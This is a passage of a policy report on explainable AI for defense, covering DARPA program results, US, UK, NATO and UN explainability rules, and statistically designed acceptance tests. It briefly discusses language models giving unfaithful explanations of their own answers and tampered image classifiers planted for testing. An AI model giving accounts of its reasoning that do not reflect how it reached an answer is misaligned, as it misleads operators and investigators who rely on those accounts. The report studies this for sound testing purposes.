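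A developer can also show the explanation after the user has formed her own opinion but before her decision is final. Cohen and colleagues tested this on 27 people with the shape puzzles. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their minds at each stage.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
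| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made participants more accurate but not more confident. Seeing the explanation afterwards raised their confidence significantly (p = 0.010), while their accuracy stayed about the same. Explanations didn't significantly help in the 100-person experiment either, where people saw them together with the AI's answer. So although the explanation may have come too late here, after participants had decided what to do about the AI's answer, timing is unlikely to be the main reason it didn't improve accuracy.

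Asking for the user's own answer first also has a drawback. The odds that participants would switch to a conflicting answer from the AI fell by about 42 percent for each extra point of confidence they had at the start. That is desirable if their confidence reflects ability, but most of their initial answers were wrong, and the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time.

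Oregon State also asked users to commit to an answer first, in this case a prediction of the agent's move. Dodge and colleagues wanted this step to make users second-guess the agent instead of passively going along with it, but they acknowledge that they never tested its effect separately. Mueller and colleagues suggest letting users ask for an explanation when they need one, because a system can't easily detect when that is.

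An explanation before the decision is more useful to an operator under time pressure if she can read it quickly. Someone learning a system's weaknesses may gain more from predicting first and reading the explanation afterward, if she sees enough cases.

### Explanations written by language models

Most of the program's teams had to build special software to get an explanation from an AI. A language model will write a fluent one on request, but the explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of whether users respond to the correctness or the tone of a model's reasoning, cites work by Agarwal and colleagues suggesting that a large share of language models' explanations don't consistently support the models' own outputs.

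DARPA's idea of training a second network to write reasons for an image classifier's labels had the same weakness. Many of the program's explanations, such as reward bars and some saliency maps, were measurements of the AI system, though they could still mislead people. The program's results therefore don't automatically apply to a language model's account of itself.

Users seem poorly equipped to tell genuine explanations from unfaithful ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw explanations one at a time rated answers equally trustworthy whether the explanations were genuine or unfaithful. It also describes research by Kim and colleagues, who found that language models' explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Marusich and colleagues found the same pattern.

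Access to evidence seems to help. In Kim and colleagues' study, people relied less on incorrect answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing a model's claims to published research, reports that sources also helped people rely on the model when it was right.

In a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, all users had ready access to the evidence documents. They saw a claim, the model's verdict and certainty, and either an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty, or no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance under these conditions. Users often consulted the documents to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

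The LSAT result shows that a language model's explanation can be very useful even if nobody knows whether it is faithful. A sound argument for option B helps the reader choose B regardless of how the model reached that answer. But such an argument is about the question rather than the AI, so it is not an explanation in the program's sense. A user could read many good arguments without learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, so faithfulness matters a great deal if she needs to predict the model's failures.

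These experiments used models that are no longer the newest, including GPT-4o in Marusich and colleagues' study. They also generated explanations with more recent models, compared the texts and predictions, and didn't expect very different results. Greater accuracy could still change how people behave. Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the AI was wrong on four out of ten, which gave users frequent reminders to be careful. If a model is wrong once in a hundred answers, its users have little reason to keep checking, and the rare mistake may come with an explanation as convincing as those for correct answers.

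### Two readings of the mixed record

These results may mean that explanations work but developers have mostly designed or tested them badly. Mueller and colleagues criticize developers for often starting from an untested idea of what makes a good explanation, building software around it, and never checking whether it helps anyone. They also object to giving all users the same explanation regardless of their goals and knowledge.

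The strongest evidence for this reading comes from experiments in which changing the design changed the result. People given the same explanation found roughly three times as many flaws when they used after-action review. Language-model explanations of LSAT questions beat those written by experts. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), a study of sale-price estimates, a standard display of which features influenced the AI tended to pull people's estimates toward the AI's, while a redesigned version did not. Poor testing could have hidden other benefits, since many of the program's studies used small groups, brief sessions or stand-ins for the intended users.

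The other reading is that explanations do little to help people decide when to trust an AI. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues as showing that explanations based on rules or features often don't improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone does. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues had 320 participants and hypotheses registered in advance, so its results are harder to blame on poor testing. Cohen and colleagues note more broadly that, in earlier research, people working with an AI often did no better than the better of the two would alone.

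An explanation comes from the same system whose answer is in doubt, so a user who can't check it independently gains little protection against the system's mistakes. Simpler aids may help as much or more. In earlier work, Marusich and colleagues improved people's decisions by telling them how uncertain the AI was. Cohen and colleagues considered a rule for the shape puzzles that accepts the AI's answer whenever its top option is far ahead of the next, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. They calculated that this rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent without anyone reading an explanation. They did this calculation after the experiment, so the rule still needs a test on new participants. Probabilities also didn't help on the LSAT questions, so they can't replace explanations in every task.

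The claim that explanations were badly designed is difficult to refute, because its defenders can blame the design for any failure. To test it, developers would have to state in advance which explanation should help which users with which decisions. DARPA wanted a computational model of explanation that could make such predictions, but the program never produced one.

Explanations seem to have helped most when they gave users something to check, such as a scene in a video, an argument about a logic question or an impossible forecast in a search tree. They did worst when users had little else to go on. Checking takes time and a method for doing it, and a test pilot assessing a new system is more likely to have both than an operator during a mission.

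## What do defense rules demand by way of explainability, and does the evidence support it?

Defense rules on AI mostly require that people understand a system or that its developers keep records others can inspect. None of the main rules clearly requires the system itself to provide explanations, the capability DARPA paid eleven teams to work on. An explainability requirement is a rule or contract term that requires a system to be understandable to specified people. Depending on the wording, a contractor might meet it with software, a training course or well-kept files, and DARPA's program tested these options very unevenly.

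### The American rules

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, while DARPA's program was still running. The principle that AI should be "traceable" comes closest to explainability, though it doesn't use the word "explainable." Relevant personnel must have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, and the methods, data sources and documentation must be transparent and auditable.

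The Department of Defense added an explainability requirement to its weapons policy in January 2023, when it issued a new version of Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The first version dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The new version requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel." Paul Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, noted in a commentary that this clause was new. He linked it to the department's ethical principles for AI and to the rise of deep learning, whose systems are often hard to explain.

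The clause is weaker than it first appears. It requires staff, rather than the system, to be able to explain the technologies and data sources, which is different from explaining a decision. An engineer who could describe how the target-recognition software works and where its training pictures came from might satisfy the clause even if nobody could tell why the weapon chose a particular truck. The directive also requires only what is "appropriate" given the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of interference with the system. The clause does not specify who the relevant personnel are.

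A separate clause requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators" so that they can make informed decisions about engaging targets, for example by clearly showing which actions are theirs and which are the system's. This is a requirement for good controls, and an operator could know how to stop an attack without knowing why the weapon began it.

Breaking Defense reported at the time that advocates and experts saw the new version as a helpful clarification that put no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

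The directive also excludes much military AI, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that don't count as weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). An analyst's image-recognition software would probably fall outside it, even if her findings later guided a strike. One example is Maven, which identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software-driven chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

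The clause that contains the word "explainable" applies to weapons, but none of the teams' published studies involved a real weapon. Several of the program's better results came from people checking images and video, which is analysts' work.

### What changed in 2026

The Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, issued a new AI strategy on January 9 (Department of War, 2026). The strategy doesn't require AI systems to be explainable. The closest it comes is the phrase "interpretable results," which describes the aim of a deterrence project. Under "Responsible AI," it instead calls for models without ideological "tuning" and without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

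The strategy also creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The explainability clause is department policy, so the board could presumably waive it, although the strategy doesn't mention the clause. Users may be affected more by the department's goal of deploying vendors' newest models within 30 days of their public release. Operators who had learned where one model fails would have to find out whether its successor fails in the same places.

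The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, replaced an earlier national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. It requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," and defines each word:

- **Reliable** systems perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robust** systems maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside their intended use.
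- **Steerable** systems allow people to shape their internal behavior toward given objectives.
- **Controllable** systems allow people to monitor their operation and results and correct them as needed.

Testers can measure the first two without knowing why a system produces a particular output. The public text doesn't mention explainability, but it orders standard testing methods and a training curriculum on what current AI can and can't do, both due within 120 days.

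The memorandum also gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text, including its explainability clause, is the latest available. The White House also ordered a classified annex, so the public documents may not contain all the rules.

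A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

In July, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported on new provisions in Congress, though the panel's approval doesn't make them law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of AI legislation describes a provision that would require the Defense Department to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice would state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, but not whether anyone understood the system.

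AI projects follow even the existing guidance unevenly. GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and four of them said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The office that helps teach the tenets had three employees in February, although it had permission to hire ten.

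These answers concern responsible AI in general, so they don't show how many projects met the explainability clause. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the department had reported 378 uses of AI in all. Still, the answers suggest that a project can advance far in development without anyone checking what its users understand.

### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets out five ethical principles. One of them, "understanding," covers a system's outputs as well as the system itself, so it comes closer than the American rules to requiring reasons for a particular result. How much a person must understand depends on their role. The policy states that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and for those it allows an audit of either the system or its outputs, as long as the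 audit satisfies the people who are formally accountable.

JSP 936, a directive the UK Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, sets out how its staff should put the principles into practice. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the senior officers responsible for that work, assesses how mature the ministry's organization and procedures are. Assessing maturity is a reasonable start, but operators can misunderstand their systems even when an organization's procedures are mature.

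NATO uses the word "explainability" most prominently, in the title of one of the six principles its members agreed on in October 2021, "Explainability and Traceability." Under this principle, AI applications are to be "appropriately understandable and transparent," including through review methods, sources and procedures. Despite the title, people rather than software could provide all of these. The principle doesn't specify who has to understand the application.

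The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding, but dozens of countries have endorsed it. One of its commitments is that defense personnel should be able to audit the methods, data and documentation behind a system. Another is that people who use a system, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limitations. The declaration explicitly links this training to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

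No treaty in force requires an autonomous weapon to be explainable. At the United Nations, governments have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under their eleven guiding principles of 2019, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons and can't transfer accountability to machines, but explainability isn't one of the principles. In 2023, the governments' expert group agreed on measures such as limiting a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, and giving its operators appropriate training and instructions.

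The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a stricter rule. In 2021 it proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The proposal concerns a weapon's effects rather than its inner workings. If a weapon attacks only radar transmitters within a marked area, its user may be able to predict and explain what it will do without knowing anything about its signal processing.

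### Who must understand what

The provisions fall into three broad groups, depending on whether a person must understand a single output, a system's general behavior and limits, or the records of its development.

| Provision | What people must understand | Who must understand it | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles (2020) | The technology, its development and its operation | Relevant personnel | Records and training |
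| Department of Defense directive, design clause (2023) | Technologies and data sources | Relevant personnel | Records, and staff who can explain them |
| Department of Defense directive, interface clause (2023) | Which actions belong to the operator and which to the system | Trained operators | Clear controls |
| White House memorandum (2026) | AI's capabilities and limitations | National security staff | A curriculum |
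| UK principles (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Systems and their outputs | Relevant people, according to role | Training, audits or explanations |
| NATO principles (2021) | AI applications | Not specified | Review procedures |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Development records | Defense personnel | Documentation |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Capabilities and limitations | Users and those who approve use | Training |
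| UN expert group (2023) | How to operate the weapon | Operators | Training and instructions |
| ICRC proposal (2021) | The weapon's effects | Not specified | Testing and limits on use |

A machine-generated explanation could help meet several of these demands, but there are other ways to meet each of them. The table doesn't mention investigators by name, although they would be the main readers of an "auditable" record after an accident.

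### How the demands fare against the evidence

The program's evidence best supports explaining single outputs, but mainly when users had time and something to check the explanation against, such as video footage. Mismatched explanations did harm, and in the Army Research Laboratory's later experiment, explanations increased reliance on the AI without significantly improving accuracy. The UK's requirement that people understand outputs is therefore reasonable, but showing an explanation on screen is poor evidence that a system meets it.

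The results support teaching people about a system's known failures over expecting them to discover failures from explanations. Users of SRI's systems learned which types of question an AI handled badly, but few people in the 4-Towers experiment noticed that agent's flaw, and researchers exposed the Amidar agent's flaw only by testing it. A tester who finds such a weakness can describe it to operators in a sentence.

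This indirectly supports the many provisions that require training on limitations. None of the teams' published experiments appears to have compared a short briefing on known failures with machine-generated explanations, which would have been the most useful comparison for people writing these rules.

The teams didn't test whether anyone could learn something useful from development records, such as design documents or descriptions of training data. The program therefore produced no experimental evidence for or against the traceability principle.

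The records are still worth having. A list of the conditions in which developers trained and tested the Amidar agent would have shown a buyer that nobody knew how it behaved in other conditions. A record of where the training pictures came from might also have raised suspicion about classifiers like the tampered ones in Carnegie Mellon's study.

The evidence also differs by audience. It is limited for operators under time pressure, somewhat better for people who have time to review a system, and nearly absent for commanders. The program's studies tested people who looked at the explanations themselves, but a commander often decides based on what her staff tell her, so an explanation may reach her as a summary without the detail she would need to check it.

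### The case for requiring explanations

The ICRC is concerned because the law of armed conflict makes people responsible for distinguishing military targets from civilians, weighing expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and taking precautions. Suppose a system reports "armored vehicle, 87 percent." A commander can accept or reject this, but she cannot examine the basis for it. If the system also marks the shape it identified as a gun barrel, she may see that it is an irrigation pipe on a farm truck. On this view, someone who approves an attack without access to any reasons for the system's output exercises judgment only formally.

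Explanations could matter just as much after an attack. If a weapon hits the wrong building, investigators have to find out whether the cause was bad training data, a design error, an operator who ignored a warning or a commander who used the weapon where she shouldn't have. The remedy, and possibly the defendant, depends on the cause. If nobody can reconstruct what the system responded to, everyone involved can blame the machine, and the UN principle that accountability can't pass to machines would be very hard to apply.

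People who put testing first can reply that armed forces already depend on a lot of equipment its users can't explain. A pilot can lawfully use a missile without understanding its seeker, but she needs to know how often it misses and what can cause the seeker to fail. Commanders are also judged legally on the information reasonably available to them, and an accurate error rate for the current conditions may be more useful to them than an explanation that highlights a shape.

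Critics can add that an explanation may be convincing but false, as the Charles River team's account of its Amidar agent nearly was. An investigator who accepted such an explanation might clear the wrong person. This is probably the strongest objection to treating any machine-generated account as evidence of what went wrong.

### The case for testing and training

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument about medicine, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials showed that it was effective. London concluded that regulators should care more about whether a medical AI has proved accurate for a specific use than about whether anyone can explain it. The White House memorandum's emphasis on reliability, robustness, testing and training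 fits this view, although the memorandum contains no argument against explanations.

The program's results give the argument some support, since explanations sometimes raised users' confidence without making them more accurate. A tested error rate carries less of this risk because an operator can see from it that the system will sometimes be wrong.

Testing has its own limits, however, and some of them are mathematical. Suppose a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials. The highest error rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

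(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 perfect trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, which would mean about 100 mistakes in 10,000 uses of the weapon. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble actual use; the Amidar agent, for example, would have passed any number of trials on the standard board.

Supporters of explanations can therefore argue that testing covers only situations that testers thought of, while an explanation may reveal a mistake in one they didn't. Critics can reply that more varied testing would be a better remedy than asking an operator to catch the mistake in the moment. That is plausible for a weakness like the Amidar agent's, but less convincing when an enemy is looking for conditions the testers missed.

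The argument also depends on the testing being done. The January strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers," and Gallego worries about a directive that compresses it. An official can reasonably decide that thorough testing makes explanations unnecessary, or that some explanations could partly make up for limited testing, but giving up both would leave operators with very little basis for trust.

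### Explanations for testers and investigators

A third position accepts much of the criticism but still supports explanations for people who have time to use them. Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher who works on military ethics, defends a version of it in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). He argues that explainability mainly benefits the people who design a system and diagnose its faults, and is much less relevant to those who use the system in the field. He also warns that users may think an explainable system makes fewer mistakes than it does.

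The program's more encouraging results fit this division of labor fairly well. Carnegie Mellon's tool for finding tampered classifiers and the after-action review for AI both let users examine a system closely without having to act on its output right away.

Operators may have only seconds to confirm a target, a problem critics raised at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An operator who doesn't have time to confirm a target also can't evaluate the machine's reasons for choosing it. Requiring an explanation would then add paperwork and make her approval look more considered than it was. For her to exercise judgment, the military would have to give her more time or fewer targets.

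Those who want explanations for everyone can answer that the operator may be the last person able to stop a mistaken attack, and that explanations don't always slow people down, since viewers of the cooking videos worked faster with them. This argument is reasonable for some operators. A team planning tomorrow's strike has hours to compare a highlighted building with other intelligence, while a crew defending a ship against missiles doesn't. The time available and whether there is independent information to check seem to matter more than whether someone is called an "operator" or a "tester."

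People who put testing first ask why investigators should trust explanations if they can mislead operators. The best answer is that an investigator can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the system with altered inputs, as the Charles River team did.

She can do this only if someone has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model. Under a policy of deploying new models within 30 days of release, the version that made the mistake may be out of service by the time an investigation starts. The program never tested the basic record-keeping in the traceability principle, but the more sophisticated explanations may be useless to her without it.

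The program's evidence supports this position more than the other two, but the support is modest. People who used the after-action review still missed most of the flaws, and they were studying a game. Nobody in the program's published studies investigated a real accident or certified a real weapon.

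## How could an explainability requirement be written so that it can be tested?

Suppose a contract for a supply drone says the system "shall provide explanations of its decisions to the operator." The contractor can comply by putting any text or heat map on the screen, and an inspector can check only that something appears. The mismatched explanations in the cooking-video study would have met this requirement, although people made more errors with them than with no AI.

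A testable requirement specifies the users, their task, the basis for comparison, the measurements and the result that counts as a pass. In the invented example below, an operator decides before each flight whether to fly the drone herself or delegate the flight to its autopilot.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Users | Qualified drone operators from the units that will receive the system. None of them helped to develop it. |
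| Task | Before each simulated supply mission, the operator has two minutes to study the flight plan and choose between the autopilot and manual control. |
| Missions | The government's tester writes 20 missions and keeps them secret from the contractor. In trial runs, the autopilot completes ten of them at least 19 times out of 20 and fails the other ten at least as often. Trained operators can fly all 20 by hand. |
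| Explanation condition | Half of the operators, chosen at random, see the system's explanations before they choose. |
| Comparison condition | The other operators use the same drone and screen without explanations. Both groups first read the same one-page briefing on the autopilot's success rate and known failures. |
| Measure | The share of correct choices, which means delegating the missions the autopilot completes and keeping the ones it fails. The tester also reports the two kinds of error separately. |
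| Threshold | Operators with explanations choose correctly at least 70 percent of the time and more often than the comparison group, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. They also delegate no larger a share of the failing missions than the comparison group does. |
| Retesting | The tester reruns all 20 missions after every software update and repeats the trial with operators if the autopilot's failures have changed. |

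Because the autopilot fails half of the missions, an operator who delegates everything scores 50 percent, and so does one who delegates nothing. An explanation that only makes people more trusting or more suspicious therefore can't pass. But a real autopilot might fail one mission in 50, and operators who rarely see a failure may stop looking for one. The trial runs also exclude missions that the autopilot completes only some of the time, and those may be the ones where an operator most needs help.

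The test includes the briefing because it is a cheap alternative to explanations. If explanations add nothing beyond a page of text about known failures, the buyer has little reason to pay for them. Apart from the explanations, the two groups' screens must be identical, because a contractor could otherwise make its explanations look good by making the version without them hard to use.

Keeping the test missions secret fits existing practice. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, reports that the Pentagon's test manual for AI already requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. But each service decides what sample sizes and statistical methods count as sufficient evidence, so the Army and the Navy could write the same requirement and accept very different evidence that it was met. Congress has ordered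 a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, due by June 2027, which could set a common standard.

### Choosing the measure

The example measures decisions rather than users' own reports. Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues describe a planned study of doctors in a set of slides, *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*. They acknowledge that their questionnaires can't show whether someone has misread the model's output, even though people answer them very consistently (Cronbach's alpha is 0.90 for one scale and 0.94 for the other). They also plan to record whether doctors' decisions agree with the model, but they expect doctors with a weaker grasp of the case to defer to the model even when it is wrong.

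The design of their study is more useful to a tester. Doctors decide whether to prescribe antibiotics in eight invented cases, which cover every combination of the official guideline, the overall clinical picture and the model's output favoring antibiotics or not. The researchers can see which of these doctors follow when they conflict. A drone trial could vary standing orders, the weather and the autopilot's forecast in the same way.

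Army-funded research bears more directly on the delegation problem. *Insights from Multidisciplinary Research on Assessment of AI Systems*, undated slides from the University of Alabama in Huntsville by Mesmer, Menon and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants see a forecast of a system's chances of success over time. Participants estimate how many of 100 complete runs would succeed and say when they would intervene. The researchers want to know whether people combine the probabilities correctly or use a shortcut, such as taking the average.

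Averaging the forecasts for each leg could be dangerous. If a flight has ten legs and the drone has an independent 95 percent chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. An operator who averages the forecasts would expect 95 percent and would delegate far too often, even though the display is accurate. The researchers were still collecting data when they made the slides.

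The same team found that even the word "reliable" is ambiguous. In 197 articles from various fields, some definitions concerned how well a system performs and others how consistently it behaves. An autopilot that makes the same dangerous error on every flight is reliable in the second sense but not the first. A contract should therefore state a success rate and the conditions under which it applies.

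### How many trials the test needs

SRI's image-guessing game gives a realistic idea of how large a benefit to expect. By the more generous of two comparisons, explanations raised players' win rate from about 61 to 69 percent. The number of independent trials needed in each condition to detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

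The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For 61 and 69 percent,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.238 + 0.214) / 0.0064 ≈ 550

So the tester needs about 550 trials with explanations and 550 without. Because the difference is squared in the formula, small gains take many more trials to detect. When SRI's players were compared with themselves, the gain was only five points, and detecting that would take about 1,390 trials in each condition.

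If the tester runs 50 trials in each condition and the true rates are again 61 and 69 percent, the chance of a statistically significant result is only about 13 percent. In roughly one such test in five, the operators with explanations would do worse than the others by chance. Any statistically significant gain would be more than twice the real one, because the observed gap has to reach about 19 points to count as significant. A contractor could make a modest aid look excellent by running several small trials and submitting the best one.

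The 550 trials also have to be independent. As in SRI's game, repeated trials by the same few people provide less information than the same number of trials by different people. Suppose 12 operators in each condition fly 46 missions each, for 552 trials per condition. If the correlation between two results from the same operator is 0.05, the correction for repeated trials divides 552 by 1 + 45 × 0.05, or 3.25. That leaves the equivalent of 170 independent trials per condition, and the test's power falls from 80 to about 34 percent.

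More missions won't fix this, because each operator's contribution approaches a limit of 1/0.05, or 20 independent trials, as the number of missions per operator grows. Twelve operators can therefore never provide the equivalent of more than 240 independent trials. The tester would need at least 28 operators in each condition, and in practice more.

The drone requirement is somewhat easier to test if the expected gain is larger. Detecting a rise in correct choices from 65 to 75 percent takes about 326 independent choices per condition. With 20 missions per operator and the same correlation, that means 32 operators in each group, or 64 in total. If the correlation is 0.10, the total rises to 96. Since the correlation isn't known in advance, a small pilot study should estimate it before the contract fixes the number of operators.

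Testing each operator both with and without explanations would reduce the effect of differences in skill. But operators can't forget what the explanations taught them, so they would have to work without explanations first, and that practice would then give the condition with explanations an advantage.

### Planted faults as an acceptance test

A delegation trial shows whether operators choose well, but a buyer may also want to know whether the explanations help inspectors find a system's faults. Nobody has a complete list of a real system's faults, so the tester can plant some, as researchers did in the program's StarCraft II study and its study of tampered image classifiers.

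For the drone, the tester could prepare 20 copies of the autopilot and make ten of them ignore crosswinds in narrow valleys. Inspectors with and without the explanations would then try to identify the faulty copies. Without the ten unaltered copies, an inspector could score perfectly by rejecting every copy.

*Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes a more realistic fault. One aircraft detector learns to recognize wings and engines, and another learns to recognize the shadow a particular aircraft casts. Both score about equally well on test pictures that resemble the training pictures, but the second will fail when there is no shadow. Saliency maps might reveal the problem by highlighting the ground beside the aircraft.

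This example is hypothetical. When Hu and colleagues compared two real detectors on aerial pictures, the maps indicated that one relied on pedestrians' heads and feet and the other more on their torsos. Neither detector had a known fault, so the comparison couldn't show whether the maps would help people pick the better one. A tester could find out by deliberately training a detector to rely on shadows.

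Planted faults can still make explanations look more useful than they are. They test whether people can find the kinds of fault the tester thought of, in copies that differ from the system the military will use. A tester who planted ten clear-cut rule-based faults in the Amidar agent could have judged the explanations successful without discovering that the agent had memorized its moves. Contractors will also learn which faults testers tend to plant. And inspectors who know that half the copies are faulty will look harder than people with no particular reason to suspect a fault.

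### Structured review as an acceptance test

In a structured review, such as the after-action review for AI, people look for faults a system already has. A contract could require a team of qualified operators to review a set number of the system's decisions, and require the contractor to respond to each problem they report.

A test would need several reviewers, since those in the Oregon State experiment found an average of only 23 percent of the known flaws. If ten people worked independently and each had a 23 percent chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.77^10, or about 93 percent. But some flaws are harder to see. If each reviewer has only a 5 percent chance of noticing one, all ten will miss it about 60 percent of the time. At the experiment's average rate, ten reviewers would also produce about 130 reports, and engineers would have to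 go through them all even though most would not identify a known flaw.

A review covers only the listed decisions and the contents of the explanation. If the explanation misrepresents the agent, reviewers may find faults in the explanation and miss those in the agent. A successful review also doesn't show that operators will delegate sensibly, because operators have less time than reviewers.

The two methods work better together. Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults and six that nobody planted. They caught 60 percent of the planted faults, so a rough estimate of the total number of natural faults is 6/0.6, or ten, which leaves four undiscovered. The natural faults may well be harder to find than the planted ones, in which case the estimate is too low. It is still more informative than a report that reviewers found six faults and the contractor fixed them.

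### What defense testers received from the program

The program's main contribution to defense testing is the Explainable AI Toolkit, software whose first version Kitware built in a one-year follow-on project. The Defense Department then gave the company a $1.7 million contract for test software. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced another $2.2 million to continue work on this toolkit and a second one. The money came through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) that develops tools for testing AI models.

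Besides software for making heat maps, XAITK's catalogue, *Capabilities by Tag*, includes after-action review for AI, the tool for finding tampered classifiers, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and a "Stakeholder Playbook" that describes what contracting officers, system evaluators and others need from explanations. A procurement official could use several of these to write a requirement.

For its test tools, the Pentagon seems to have adopted mainly saliency maps, the form of explanation at the bottom of the psychology team's scorecard, and mostly not the methods for finding out whether explanations help people. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing, and OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*, a guide to software that brings the JATIC tools together, both describe the toolkit as a way to generate saliency maps. The other tools in the guide check datasets and models,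 and none of them tests users.

OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* says that a reasonable map can take 1,000 or more runs of the model, each with different parts of the picture covered. At that rate, mapping 10,000 pictures would take at least ten million runs. OpenTeams recommends maps only for a few interesting pictures, such as those on which two models disagree, and notes that a person generally has to interpret the maps.

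The maps also depend on the tester's settings. Too few runs can produce spurious patches, and the color used to cover parts of the picture can distort the model's output. The color scale differs from map to map, so the same red can stand for a strong influence in one picture and a weak one in another. A contract that relies on such maps should specify these settings in advance.

The toolkit's saliency package was still available in February 2026, when DepScope's software index listed version 0.14.2 in its entry *xaitk-saliency*. OpenTeams maintains *checkmaite*, the integrating software it created for JATIC. JATIC's position is less clear, because the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office this fall. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office promised to continue its existing programs but removed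 most details of its leadership from its website. She doesn't mention JATIC. There is no public evidence that the military has accepted or rejected a system because of the toolkit's maps.

The Army separately funded Kitware and Penn State to combine the after-action review with diagrams of an agent's possible future moves, and to make both work with different agents and war games. Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation* names an Army Research Laboratory simulation, Battlespace, as the first test. The project's two-year term ended in February 2026. Its page describes the plan but gives no results.

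### What testing would cost

Operators' time is probably the largest expense. If the drone trial takes each of the 64 operators four hours, including instruction, it uses 256 working hours, besides those spent writing missions and running the simulator. This is affordable for a major system but hard to justify for a minor one. Skilled operators are also scarce, and those who have taken the test can't take it again with the same missions.

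Running a full trial after each of four updates a year would take more than 1,000 operator-hours. The Department of War's 30-day goal for deploying new models leaves little time for these trials, and Courtney reports that permission to run new software on military networks already takes three to six months or longer. Courtney proposes matching the approval process to the risk, with automated approval in 72 hours for tools like document summarizers, a 15-day review for aids like logistics software, and full testing for safety-critical systems such as autonomous weapons.

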